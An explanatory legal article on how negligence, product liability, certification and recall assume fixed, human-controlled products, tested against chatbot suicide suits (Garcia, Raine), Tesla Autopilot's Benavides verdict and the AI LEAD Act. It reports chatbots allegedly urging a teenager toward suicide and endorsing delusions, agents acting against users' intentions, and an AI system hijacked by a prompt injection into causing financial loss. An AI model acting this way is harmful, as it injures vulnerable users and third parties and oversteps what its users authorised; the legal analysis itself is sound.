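# Which assumptions of product-safety law fail when a product acts autonomously

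## How product-safety law works and what it assumes

Product-safety law governs how safe goods must be and who pays when they injure someone. It has four main branches. Under negligence law, people and firms are liable for harm they cause by failing to take reasonable care. Under product liability, manufacturers and sellers must pay for harm from defective products, often without proof of carelessness. Certification is a check that a product meets safety requirements before sale, and recall is the duty to repair, replace or withdraw unsafe products after sale. Judges and legislators developed most of these rules in the twentieth century for goods such as cars, power tools and bottled drinks. Courts and regulators now have to apply them to artificial intelligence (AI), including software that changes after release and AI agents, which pursue a goal by choosing and taking actions themselves.

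An ordinary toaster shows how the branches work. Suppose its heating element can stay on after the toast pops up, and one evening it sets fire to the cabinet above it. In April 2000 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC, 2000) announced the recall of about 95,000 Proctor-Silex toasters with this hazard.

### Negligence

The owner of the burnt kitchen can sue the manufacturer for negligence. The owner must prove that the manufacturer owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused harm of a kind the law compensates.

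A toaster manufacturer's duty of care is seldom disputed today, but most negligence claims against manufacturers once failed because courts found no such duty. After the English case of Winterbottom v. Wright (1842), a person could sue a manufacturer for negligence only if the two had a contract, and a customer who bought from a shop had no contract with the manufacturer. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) traces how American courts abandoned this requirement, beginning with New York in 1916.

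For breach, the best-known test comes from Judge Learned Hand's opinion in the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947). In January 1944 a barge loaded with flour, the Anna C, broke away from a New York pier after two men from a tug had adjusted its lines. It drifted onto a tanker's propeller, which holed it, and it sank. The barge's attendant had been ashore for twenty-one hours. Hand reasoned that the barge owner's duty depended on the probability that the barge would break loose (P), the gravity of the injury if it did (L), and the burden of adequate precautions (B). Care is lacking if

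B < P × L

Suppose that one toaster in 50,000 starts a fire during its working life and that the average fire costs $150,000. P × L is then $3 per toaster. A thermal cut-off breaks the circuit when the toaster overheats. If adding one for $1 per toaster would have prevented those fires, a manufacturer who left it out was careless. If it cost $5, leaving it out would have been reasonable, and the owner of the kitchen would bear the loss. The part's effectiveness also matters, because a $1 cut-off that prevents only a quarter of the fires saves 75 cents per toaster, which is less than it costs.

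Hand offered the algebra tentatively and put no figures into it. He wrote that P and L vary with place and time, since a barge is more likely to break loose when a storm threatens and can do more damage in a crowded harbour. He also thought an owner should expect other people to be careless, because barges were constantly being moved in and out of the wartime piers and somebody might well do the work badly. P therefore reflects foreseeability, which is whether a reasonable person in the defendant's position would have anticipated this kind of harm.

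Causation has a factual and a legal part. A breach is a factual cause if the harm would not have happened without it. The Second Circuit applied this test separately to the barge's collision and its sinking. The men from the tug would have ignored an attendant's protest about the lines, so the attendant's absence did not cause the collision. It did cause the sinking, because an attendant would have found the leak, and two nearby tugs had pumps that could have kept the barge afloat. The barge's owner could therefore recover all of its collision losses from the other companies, but only two thirds of its losses from the sinking.

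A breach is a legal cause if its link to the harm is also close enough to justify liability. When a toaster fire spreads to the flat upstairs, the link is clearly close enough. If a motorist three streets away crashes while staring at the smoke, a court would probably find the link too remote, even though the crash would not have happened if the toaster had had a cut-off.

### Product liability

Negligence is hard for most customers to prove, because much of the evidence about what the manufacturer's engineers knew is in the manufacturer's own files. Justice Roger Traynor of the Supreme Court of California proposed removing this burden in Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co. (1944), a case about an exploding bottle. He argued that manufacturers should be liable for defective products without proof of carelessness, because they can anticipate hazards better than their customers can. The full court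 adopted this rule, known as strict liability, in Greenman v. Yuba Power Products (1963).

The idea spread through the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars that publishes summaries of judge-made law called Restatements. These are very influential, but they bind a court only once it adopts them. Almost every state adopted section 402A of the Second Restatement of Torts (1965) within a few years. It makes anyone in the business of selling a product liable for physical harm from a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous to the user or consumer", even if the seller took all possible care (reprinted in CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a chapter of an open casebook).

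Liability then depended on whether the product had a defect, and US law came to distinguish three kinds. A toaster has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, for example because a worker soldered its switch badly. It has a design defect if the design itself is unsafe, as when every toaster in the line lacks a cut-off. It has a warning defect if the instructions leave out something the user needed to know, such as the danger of running it under a cabinet. Manufacturing defects are the easiest to judge because a court can compare the bad unit with the good ones, which it can't do when every unit is the same.

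Courts have two tests for design defects, and in *Barker v. Lull Engineering Co.* (1978) the Supreme Court of California let an injured person win under either. Ray Barker, filling in for the regular operator of a high-lift loader, was raising lumber on sloping ground when the load seemed to tip. He jumped clear, but a falling piece of lumber seriously injured him. The loader had no outriggers to steady it, no roll bar and no seat belt. Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if the product is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. Under the risk-utility test, which the court called risk-benefit, the jury weighs the gravity and likelihood of the danger against the feasibility, cost and drawbacks of a safer design.

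The consumer-expectations test is easy to apply to the stuck heating element, because anybody who has used a toaster expects it to switch off when the toast pops up. The test is harder to apply to hazards that users never think about. In Ford Motor Co. v. Trejo (2017), a Nevada case about a vehicle rollover, Ford argued that consumers have no expectations about the strength-to-weight ratio of a roof. The court disagreed and let the jury hear experts on the point. Obvious dangers are also a problem for the test. Read literally, section 402A protected the seller of a mower with a visibly unguarded opening, because the opening could not surprise any buyer, but the California court had refused to accept that result.

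The risk-utility test looks much like the Hand formula, but the Supreme Court of California insisted on two differences. The jury judges the product with hindsight, so a manufacturer who took every reasonable precaution may still lose. And once the injured person shows that the design caused the injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks.

Section 2 of the Third Restatement (1998) dropped consumer expectations as a separate test for design. Under it, a design is defective when a "reasonable alternative design" would have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission left the product not reasonably safe. The injured person ordinarily has to prove that such an alternative existed. In the case of the burnt kitchen, that means finding an engineer who can describe the missing cut-off and say what it would have cost. Clune notes that the drafters acknowledged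 the return towards Hand's formula, and objects that it restores the burdens strict liability was meant to lift.

By Clune's count, seven states keep the classic consumer-expectations test, fifteen and the District of Columbia combine a risk-utility test with a requirement to prove an alternative design, and the rest use mixtures. California now reserves the consumer-expectations test for cases simple enough for jurors to decide from everyday experience. The tests may differ less in practice, because a survey Clune cites found that injured people in states with the classic test almost always offered evidence of an alternative design anyway.

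### The European model

Europe adopted strict liability later, in a single text, the Council of the European Communities' *Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (1985). It applies one definition of defect to every kind of flaw. A product is defective when it lacks the safety a person is entitled to expect, taking into account its presentation, its reasonably expected use and the time when the producer put it into circulation. The injured person must prove the damage, the defect and the causal link between them, but not fault.

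The producer has several defences. It is not liable if it shows that the defect probably arose after the product left its control, or that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect. Member states may remove the second defence. Claims expire ten years after the producer put the particular item into circulation. These rules still cover products placed on the market before 9 December 2026 (Baker McKenzie, 2025), and a 2024 directive covers later ones.

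### Certification and recall

Negligence and product liability start with an injury. Certification and recall are meant to prevent injuries, and neither requires proof that a particular product caused a particular harm.

In Europe, a manufacturer must put a toaster through a conformity assessment, the procedure that checks a product against legal requirements, before placing it on the market. For simple appliances, the manufacturer itself tests the design, compiles a technical file, signs a declaration and attaches the CE mark. An independent body must examine riskier products, including many medical devices. The United States has no general government approval for toasters, but manufacturers commonly pay a private laboratory such as UL to test samples against a published standard and then print its logo on the appliance.

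A certificate is evidence that a product is safe, but it doesn't guarantee it. The Proctor-Silex toasters of 2000 carried the UL logo, but CPSC recorded at least 24 complaints of elements that stayed on, with three food fires that damaged kitchen cabinets. A certificate also gives the manufacturer little protection in court. Under the European directive of 1985, complying with mandatory rules is a defence only if the rules themselves caused the defect.

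Under the U.S. Code's *15 USC 2064*, a manufacturer, distributor or retailer that learns of a defect that could create a substantial hazard must immediately inform the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC). Firms should generally report within 24 hours and not wait for certainty, according to CPSC's *When do I need to report a hazardous product?* If the hazard is substantial, the commission can order the firm to choose between repair, replacement and refund under the Code of Federal Regulations (2023). In practice, many firms recall products voluntarily. Panasonic is offering refunds for about 11,480 toaster ovens with poorly covered power cords, according to CPSC's *Panasonic Recalls Electric Toaster Ovens Due to Shock and Fire Hazards* (2026). CPSC says an earlier recall of Black & Decker toasters, whose elements could stay on, covered 2.1 million units.

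### What the rules take for granted

The four branches differ in purpose and in what a claimant or regulator must show, but they share seven assumptions about what a product is and how it hurts people. Some of these assumptions appear in the wording of a rule, and others only in what someone must prove.

Strict product liability assumes that there is a product and that somebody has sold it. Section 402A applies to one who "sells any product", and the 1985 directive covers movable goods and electricity. Haircuts and legal advice are services, so people harmed by them generally have to rely on contract law or on negligence, which requires neither a product nor a sale.

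Product-safety law assumes that a product's design is fixed at the time of sale. Of the seven assumptions, this one is the most deeply embedded in the texts. Under section 402A, the product must reach the user "without substantial change in the condition in which it is sold". Section 2 of the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* places the defect "at the time of sale or distribution". The title of the Restatement's main chapter also refers to the time of sale, though a second chapter deals with liability on other grounds. In Europe, the defence for later defects and the ten-year limit are both tied to the day the producer put the item into circulation. Certification also assumes a fixed design, since a laboratory's test of a sample toaster in March applies to toasters made in June only if they are alike.

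Product-safety law assumes that a product has a specified purpose. This matters most in certification, where the tester chooses which hazards to look for based on the intended purpose, the use the manufacturer specifies. A toaster is for browning bread, so nobody tests it as a room heater. Product liability also covers some uses the manufacturer didn't intend. The jury in Barker's case was told that the loader was defective only if it was unreasonably dangerous for its "intended use", and the Supreme Court of California reversed the verdict partly because the proper standard was reasonably foreseeable use.

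Product-safety law assumes that a person uses the product, and in foreseeable ways. The loader's manufacturer blamed Barker's inexperience and the choice of steep ground, a typical defence that the machine did what its operator made it do. Under the 1985 directive, too, a court can reduce or refuse compensation when the injured person was at fault, and it judges safety by the use that the producer could reasonably expect. In negligence, the same assumption is part of estimating P, the probability of harm. No one has to predict the exact accident, as Hand's remarks about hasty work on the piers show. Whether an event counts as foreseeable can depend heavily on how generally a court describes it, since an overheating toaster is far easier to foresee than the particular sequence that burnt one kitchen.

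Product-safety law assumes that harm can be traced to a flaw and to a maker. The Council of the European Communities required the injured person to prove the defect and that it caused the harm. American courts differ over how exact the proof must be. In Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma (2007), the rear axle of a pickup truck had come loose, and the parties disputed whether this caused a crash or resulted from it. The Supreme Court of Texas ordered a new trial because the jury had not decided whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. It also said that an injured person needs competent evidence of one particular defect and has to rule out other explanations for the accident. California has been more lenient. Under the consumer-expectations test, circumstantial evidence may be enough even when the accident has destroyed the proof of what went wrong.

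The law depends less on there being a single maker. Under the 1985 directive, importers and firms that put their own brand on a product count as producers, and so does a shop that cannot name its supplier. If several parties are liable for the same damage, each is liable for all of it. The injured person still has to find at least one firm in the supply chain that the law treats as responsible.

The law assumes that the harm is physical. Section 402A is limited to physical harm to people or property. The 1985 directive covers death, injury and damage to private property above a threshold of 500 ECU (the forerunner of the euro), but excludes damage to the defective product itself. Neither covers pure economic loss, which is lost money that does not follow from injury to a person or damage to property. If a toaster burns down a bakery, the baker's lost earnings follow from the damage to the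 building, but a café next door that loses a week's trade because the fire brigade closes the street has suffered pure economic loss. Courts usually refuse damages for such loss in negligence too, with exceptions such as careless professional advice, and leave people to protect themselves by contract or insurance.

Product-safety law assumes that unsafe units can be withdrawn through a recall, which requires separate objects that owners can send back, throw away or have repaired. Even for toasters, this works only partly. CPSC's *Low return rate prompts second notice* (1991) repeated a warning about 8,857 Toastmaster appliances with a faulty switch because few owners had responded to the first notice a year earlier.

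### Adaptation and autonomy

Learning and acting autonomously are separate properties that create problems for different rules, though discussions of AI and liability often treat them as one novelty.

Adaptation means the product changes after release, through learning, stored memory or updates by its maker. A toaster whose manufacturer updates its heating program after sale is adaptive, even though it does nothing until someone presses the lever. Autonomy means the product chooses its actions. A kitchen appliance that decides when to switch itself on, and orders bread when the bin is empty, is autonomous even if its software hasn't changed since it left the factory. Its behaviour can still vary from day to day because it responds to different situations.

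| Assumption | Pressure from adaptation | Pressure from autonomy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| There is a product, and somebody has sold it | Continuing updates resemble a service | Little |
| The design is fixed at sale | The version that did the harm may not have existed at sale | Little, if the software stays the same |
| The product has a specified purpose | An update can add uses that nobody tested | A broad goal leaves the product to choose its own tasks |
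| A person uses it in foreseeable ways | Behaviour learnt in one home may surprise a later owner | The harmful step may be one that no person chose |
| Harm can be traced to a flaw and a maker | The old version may be gone, and the owner's data may have shaped the new one | A bad choice may have no identifiable flaw behind it, and may depend on other firms' systems |
| The harm is physical | Little | An agent with access to a bank account can lose money without damaging anything |
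| Unsafe units can be withdrawn | A remote update can reach every unit, but a later one can bring the fault back | A repair does not undo actions the product has already taken |

Many AI agents both change over time and take steps that nobody requested. An agent with a memory of past tasks may behave differently in its tenth week because of something it stored in the second. An injured person would then have to establish both which version of the agent caused the harm and why it acted as it did. It helps to separate the two properties because they raise different legal questions. If an update introduced the fault, the dispute is about timing and who controlled the change. If unchanged software took a step that nobody requested, a court has to decide whether anyone should have foreseen that step, which a complete record of versions would not settle.

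Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy, gives an example of the second situation in the newsletter Hyperdimensional. An AI system follows a prompt injection, an instruction that an attacker has hidden in material the system reads, and a third party loses money as a result. This can happen even if the system has not changed since release. The user may have had no way to foresee it, the attacker may be impossible to find, and the loss is purely economic. The usual answer to economic loss is that people can protect themselves by agreement, but that is of little help here because the third party has no contract with the developer.

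The question of whether software counts as a product at all comes before any question about what it learnt or did autonomously. It arises even for a spreadsheet program that never updates and does nothing without a click, because the program is intangible and its users usually hold a licence instead of owning a copy. According to Ball, American software companies have mostly relied on contracts that supply their programs "as-is" and disclaim liability, an approach that courts rejected for physical goods during the rise of strict liability.

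## Chatbot injury lawsuits: is software a product?

Lawsuits over chatbots are the main reason American courts are now deciding whether software is a product. In an early and much-discussed ruling in May 2025, *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida refused to dismiss most of a mother's claims over the death of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III.

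Character Technologies runs Character.AI, an app for chatting with AI characters that imitate celebrities, fictional people or professionals. Sewell downloaded it in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. His mother, Megan Garcia, alleged that he became addicted within a couple of months, withdrew to his bedroom and gave up basketball. A therapist who did not know about the app blamed social media. In February 2024 his parents took away his phone. Five days later he found it and asked a character playing Daenerys Targaryen what she would say if he came home to her right now. The reply urged him to come, and moments later he took his own life.

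Garcia sued the company, its two founders and Google, which had employed the founders before they started the company and later rehired them. The defendants asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case before any evidence was available, so she had to assume that Garcia's factual allegations were true. She dismissed only one of the claims against these defendants, the one for intentional infliction of emotional distress.

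### What depends on the answer

Garcia's strict-liability claims depended on the chatbot counting as a product. If it did not, she would have had to prove carelessness or rely on her other claims, such as the one for deceptive practices. A claimant in California would also lose the rule from Barker's case that makes the manufacturer justify its design. Under the official commentary to section 402A, a disclaimer does not defeat a strict-liability claim, whereas a software company's "as-is" terms can limit some other claims by its users.

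American courts have often kept software outside product liability, partly because a firm that licenses a program, hosts it and keeps updating it seems to be providing a service. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026), an article in a University of Minnesota law journal, notes that this has been the typical view.

Much software also delivers information, and courts have long refused to impose strict liability for words and ideas. In Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons (1991), two people who relied on a mushroom encyclopedia ate poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. The federal appeals court for the western states held that the ideas in the book were not a product. It distinguished the book from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products because pilots use them much like a compass. The court also suggested in passing that software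 might be a product when it fails to do what its makers designed it to do.

The Restatements did not settle the question for Conway. Section 402A gives examples of products, such as a car, a water heater and a chair, but no definition. The Third Restatement defines products as tangible goods and adds other things, such as electricity, that people distribute and use in a similar enough way. Recent decisions on apps differed. In 2022 a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product in a suit by a person hit by a Lyft driver, alleging that the app had distracted the driver. In 2023 a California state judge found Facebook closer to a service, while a federal judge in the same state let product claims over specific features of social media platforms go ahead.

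### Separating the app from its ideas

Conway followed the Lyft approach and separated Garcia's complaints about content, including sexual conversations and remarks about suicide, from her complaints about design. Garcia alleged that the app did not confirm users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent material, and made its characters imitate human habits such as stuttering and pausing to type. Conway reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of these alleged design defects. She held that Character.AI was a product "so far as" the claims arose from defects in the app and not from ideas or expressions within it.

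This line is harder to draw for a chatbot than for the Lyft app, which could distract a driver whatever words were on the screen. Sewell's alleged injury came through words that the design produced. The exclusion for ideas would exclude very little if every harmful sentence counted as the result of a design choice. But if courts apply it strictly, claimants must rely on features such as the missing age check and prove that fixing them would have prevented the death. That could be difficult in Garcia's case because the app was rated for ages twelve and over at the time, so a check that only enforced the rating would have let a 14-year-old in.

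### The free-speech defence

Character Technologies argued that the First Amendment barred all of Garcia's claims because the characters' output was speech that users had a right to receive. This defence has a long record of success for older media. The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank, cites many cases in which courts dismissed negligence and product-liability claims over harmful speech, including some brought after a minor's suicide. Garcia replied that the Constitution protects human expression and that a chatbot generates predicted responses without understanding them, according to Law360's *AI Chatbot Is A Product, Outputs Not Protected Speech, Mother Contends*.

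Conway accepted that the company could assert its users' rights, as a beer seller had once asserted its customers' rights. But she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. The defendants had compared the characters to those in video games without explaining why words strung together by a language model express anything. She also relied on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett of the US Supreme Court, who asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves it to a language model to identify hateful posts.

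The free-speech group FIRE called this analysis cursory in *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*. Its criticism has some merit, because the defence rested on the rights of listeners, and a reader can value a text whatever produced it. Conway left the question open, so the defence could be raised again.

Chatbot makers have had less protection from Section 230, a federal law that shields websites from liability for what their users post. A chatbot composes its own replies, and courts have rejected the defence, according to Stan (2026) in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*. Stan also reports that Character.AI settled. Garcia's case therefore ended without a verdict, and no appeals court reviewed Conway's reasoning, which does not bind other judges. Goldman (2025) warned in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that such early wins may give claimants false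 hope.

### Raine and Nazario

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide in April 2025, are suing OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, in San Francisco. Adam began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes. His parents allege that it later encouraged him to harm himself and instructed him in how to do so. According to MLex's *OpenAI* case file, their claims include strict liability and negligence, for both defective design and failure to warn. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) reports that OpenAI's filings describe ChatGPT as a "software based service". That description puts the question of whether software is a product in dispute again.

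In February 2026 a California court grouped Raine with other suits against OpenAI under the title *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026). The title is not a ruling on whether ChatGPT is a product. By August, Judge Ethan Schulman had appointed four lead lawyers and a steering committee for the claimants, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

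Nazario v. ByteDance concerns software that selects material instead of writing it. Zackery Nazario, who was 15, died in 2023 while riding on top of a New York subway train, and his mother alleged that social media algorithms had fed him videos of the stunt. A New York trial court let product-liability and negligence claims over the algorithms' design proceed (Restrepo, Restrepo and colleagues, 2026, *When AI output tips to bad but nobody notices*). Because third parties made the videos, design and content are easier to separate here than in Raine, but Section 230 is also a more serious obstacle for Nazario's mother than for the Raines.

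Juries have started to accept arguments about design. In March 2026, verdicts in New Mexico and California held social media companies liable for harm to minors, according to Bloomberg Government's *Federal MDL Trial Tests Liability for Social Platforms* (2026). Law360's *Meta, YouTube Lose Bid To Void $6M Addiction Verdict* reports that a Los Angeles judge later refused to overturn a $6 million verdict against Meta and Google. In that litigation, the court had dismissed the product-liability claims in 2023 but let negligence claims continue, so claimants can still win if a court rejects their argument that software is a product.

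### When the victim's own act causes the harm

Even if a chatbot is a defective product, suicide is the victim's own act. American courts traditionally regarded suicide as a deliberate choice, so they treated it as an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the chain of legal causation.

One exception is that a hospital or jail may have to prevent a suicide because it has custody of the person and can watch and restrain them. Under section 455 of the Second Restatement, a careless defendant is also liable if its conduct causes a mental disorder that leaves the victim unable to understand the act or resist the impulse. Some courts ask only whether the suicide was foreseeable.

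Garcia conceded that nobody at Character Technologies had physical custody of her son. Conway instead based the duty of care on Florida's rule that anyone whose activity creates a general and foreseeable risk to others, and who can control that risk, must take precautions. Garcia had alleged that the defendants knew the dangers, partly from research by Google employees, and released the app anyway.

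A duty does not prove causation, but Garcia's warning claim offered a way around the problem of Sewell's choice by relying on what his parent would have done. She alleged that she would have kept him off the app if she had known its dangers. Under Florida law, such a claim fails if the claimant ignored the warnings provided or already knew the risk, but Conway did not require Garcia to show a history of obeying warnings.

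Claimants also argue that suicide is the danger that made the design defective. If a window guard gives way, its maker cannot escape liability by saying that the child chose to lean on it. Claimants further argue that the chatbot helped create the victim's state of mind. The families suing OpenAI allege that ChatGPT reinforced delusions and endorsed suicidal thoughts, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI blamed Adam's misuse of ChatGPT and said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. A jury may have to decide whether those messages were a real safeguard or were outweighed by the rest of the conversation.

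Causation is even harder to prove when a user harms someone else. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself, and separate state and federal lawsuits blame ChatGPT for the deaths. Daily Journal (2026) reports that a federal judge refused to halt the case over Soelberg's suicide in April 2026. Strict liability can protect bystanders like Adams, who never used the product, but her estate must connect the chatbot to a killing by another person. In a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

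### The AI LEAD Act

Europe's 2024 directive treats software as a product. In the United States, the AI LEAD Act would do the same for AI systems and let people harmed by them sue under federal law. Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced it in September 2025. Developers would be liable for careless design, inadequate warnings, broken promises about the system, and defects that made it unreasonably dangerous. They could not use contract terms to escape that liability. Claimants would still have to prove causation, which is difficult when the harm is a suicide.

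The bill went to the Senate Judiciary Committee. A year later, on 30 September 2026, senators from both parties were still pressing to hold makers and users of advanced AI civilly and criminally liable, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

### Character.AI's bankruptcy

A successful claim is worth little if the defendant cannot pay. On 12 October 2026 Character Technologies filed for Chapter 11 bankruptcy, in which a company reorganises or sells its assets under court supervision. Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) quotes a filing in which the company blamed high costs and "potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement". The company owed more than $50 million and had a baseline offer of $20 million from Disney, according to Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*.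 On 4 November the court approved bidding rules for the sale, according to the company's *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

A bankruptcy filing automatically pauses lawsuits against the company. Injured people must submit their claims in the bankruptcy, where those claims usually rank behind secured lenders and the costs of the case. If the assets sold for $20 million and the debts were $50 million, creditors would receive at most 40 cents on the dollar on average, and injured people would probably receive less. A buyer in bankruptcy usually takes the assets free of earlier claims.

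The pause does not ordinarily protect other defendants, so Conway's ruling on Google is important. She let Garcia pursue Google as the maker of a component, based on allegations that the underlying model originated at Google and that Google supplied processors the app could not run without. If other courts agree, claimants can use product liability to sue a supplier that can pay.

### Software that acts

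The speech defence is weaker when software takes actions as well as producing text. An AI agent that deletes a company's files is not expressing an idea, and the damage does not depend on anyone reading its output and deciding how to act. Conway's reasoning about app design would apply more easily to such a case than to a conversation.

Garcia could name particular features that people had chosen to include or leave out, but an agent may choose a harmful step without any single feature being obviously at fault. The claimant would then have to show that a safer design, such as one requiring approval before deletions, would have prevented the harm. Conway also did not have to decide which version of the app was defective, or whether an update counts as a new sale, although Sewell used Character.AI for more than ten months.

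Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026 on grounds that depend less on whether software is a product. The suits mainly accuse the company of making unfounded claims about safety, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). They also cite agents that acted against their users' intentions, and Iowa's suit has a separate count over how OpenAI tested autonomous agents.

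## Tesla Autopilot in court: who was supposed to be driving?

The lawsuits over Tesla's Autopilot test the assumption that a person controls the product and uses it in foreseeable ways. Autopilot steers the car and keeps its distance from the vehicle ahead, while the driver is supposed to watch the road and take over when necessary. In August 2025, in *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami held Tesla partly responsible for a death that happened while the driver was reaching for his phone.

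### The crash on Card Sound Road

Judge Beth Bloom, of the federal trial court in Miami, set out the facts before trial in her *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025). On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving his Model S on a mostly unlit two-lane road in Key Largo, a few miles from his home. Autopilot limited the car to 45 mph on that kind of road, but McGee pressed the accelerator and took it to 62. About a minute before the crash, the display showed a message that cruise control would not brake while he pressed the accelerator. The car kept steering, and McGee then dropped his phone and reached down for it.

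The road ended at a T-junction with a stop sign and a flashing red light. The car detected the stop sign, the end of the road, a parked Chevrolet Tahoe and a pedestrian, but it sounded no alarm and did not brake. It hit the Tahoe, which struck Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. She died and he was badly hurt.

McGee told the emergency operator that he had been looking down. He later testified that he knew the car could not drive itself and that stopping at signs was his job. But he had thought of Autopilot as a copilot and expected it to stop for a parked car. The Society of Automotive Engineers, which grades driving automation, puts Autopilot at Level 2, where the driver must supervise constantly and remains responsible. McGee understood that rule, but he seems to have overestimated how well the system would compensate if he broke it.

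### Foreseeable misuse

Tesla argued that McGee alone caused the crash. But Florida courts, like the California court in Barker's case, judge a design by its reasonably foreseeable uses, which can include careless ones. A power saw may be defective because it has no guard, even if the man whose hand slipped may also be at fault.

The claimants also argued that Autopilot made carelessness more likely. A driver whose car steers well for miles has little to do, and his attention drifts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal car-safety regulator, reached a similar conclusion after investigating Autopilot crashes. It found that the system encouraged drivers to trust it by controlling so much of the driving, while its checks did too little to keep them attentive.

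McGee's record supported this. When a driver ignored repeated warnings, Autopilot switched itself off for the rest of the drive, an event called a "strikeout" in the court papers. McGee had 23 strikeouts in three months of owning the car. He often cleared them by pulling over and shifting into Park and back into Drive, then continued using Autopilot. On the day of the crash he had already had one strikeout, and one more chime would have triggered another. Tesla's systems recorded all this, but the company did not significantly restrict his use of the feature.

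The claimants said that Tesla should have monitored drivers better, made the car brake or sound an alarm for the obstacles it detected, and kept Autopilot off roads it was not designed for. Tesla had written in the owner's manual that Autopilot's steering feature was only for highways and limited-access roads. General Motors already confined its Super Cruise system to approved roads, and federal crash investigators had recommended such limits after a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016.

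In its post-trial motion, Tesla (2025) replied that more than 70 models had driver assistance in 2019 and only one, a Cadillac designed for hands-free driving, restricted it by location. Florida law also requires jurors to judge a design by the state of the art when the product was made. Tesla's argument about braking is stronger than the claimants'. Emergency braking in 2019 was meant for vehicles ahead in the same lane, and a system that braked for everything beside the road would have caused many false alarms. Tesla said the claimants never identified a car that would have stopped in McGee's situation.

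Tesla's case on monitoring is weaker. Tesla stressed that the car had detected McGee's hands on the wheel for the last twenty seconds, but he was looking for his phone at the time, so detecting his hands was a poor check on his attention. The claimants' expert Alan Moore proposed suspending the steering feature for a week after three forced disengagements. Under the Hand formula, the small burden per car of such a software change is weighed against a risk that Tesla could see in its own records.

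It is harder to show that better monitoring would have prevented this crash. Moore and the claimants' other main expert, Mary Cummings, conceded that McGee might have reached for his phone in any car. Bloom did not require the claimants to rule that out. They needed evidence that a defect was, more likely than not, a substantial factor in the crash, and she held that a crash can have more than one legal cause. Tesla warned that courts following this logic would punish useful inventions, because any safety feature "from the seatbelt on up" may embolden a reckless driver. The comparison is imperfect because a seatbelt does not take over any of the driver's work. The defence law firm WSHB still sees the case as one of driver misuse, not defective design.

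How hard the driver presses the accelerator can matter too. McGee never pressed it more than a fifth of the way down, which left Autopilot engaged, at least in part. In a later Texas crash that killed a 76-year-old woman in her home, the driver pressed it all the way down, overriding Autopilot, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. It would be much harder to argue that the Texas driver was relying on the car to drive.

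### Warnings and other claims

Tesla also argued that everyone knows driving without looking is dangerous. Bloom thought the relevant question was whether everyone knows it is dangerous to rely on Autopilot to avoid a collision. The name suggested a capable system, and two days before the crash Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had predicted that human intervention would soon make driving less safe. In a German survey that Tesla commissioned, 47 of 675 drivers thought the car could drive itself.

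The car's display told drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. Bloom noted that these messages were instructions rather than warnings because they did not mention injury or death. The manual did mention those risks, but McGee had never opened it, which would normally defeat a warning claim in Florida. Bloom still left the claim to the jury because Cummings had testified that the manual, which drivers had to read on the touchscreen, was hard to use.

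She dismissed a claim for a manufacturing defect. The claimants had suggested that mistakes in developing AI software might count as one, but they had no evidence that McGee's car departed from Tesla's intended design. Most claims about software are likely to face the same problem, because a fault in the code is usually present in every copy. This leads claimants to rely on the tests for design defects instead.

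### From $129 million to $243 million

The jury put the victims' losses at $129 million and divided the fault between McGee and Tesla. It also ordered Tesla alone to pay punitive damages, which punish especially bad conduct. The figures come from the Express Tribune's *Florida jury orders Tesla to pay $243m in 2019 autopilot crash* (2025).

| Step | Amount |
| --- | --- |
| Total compensation | $129 million |
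| McGee's share (67%) | $86.4 million |
| Tesla's share (33%) | $42.6 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million |
| Tesla's total | $242.6 million |

McGee was not a defendant because he had already settled with the victims. Florida makes each party pay only for its own share of the fault, so Tesla did not owe McGee's 67 per cent. Under the 1985 European directive, Tesla would have owed the victims full compensation.

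Marquette University Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that the same division of fault would have left McGee with nothing in most states if he had been the one injured. These states refuse compensation to a person who was mostly to blame. Most people killed in Autopilot crashes were the drivers, so the verdict helps their families less than its size suggests.

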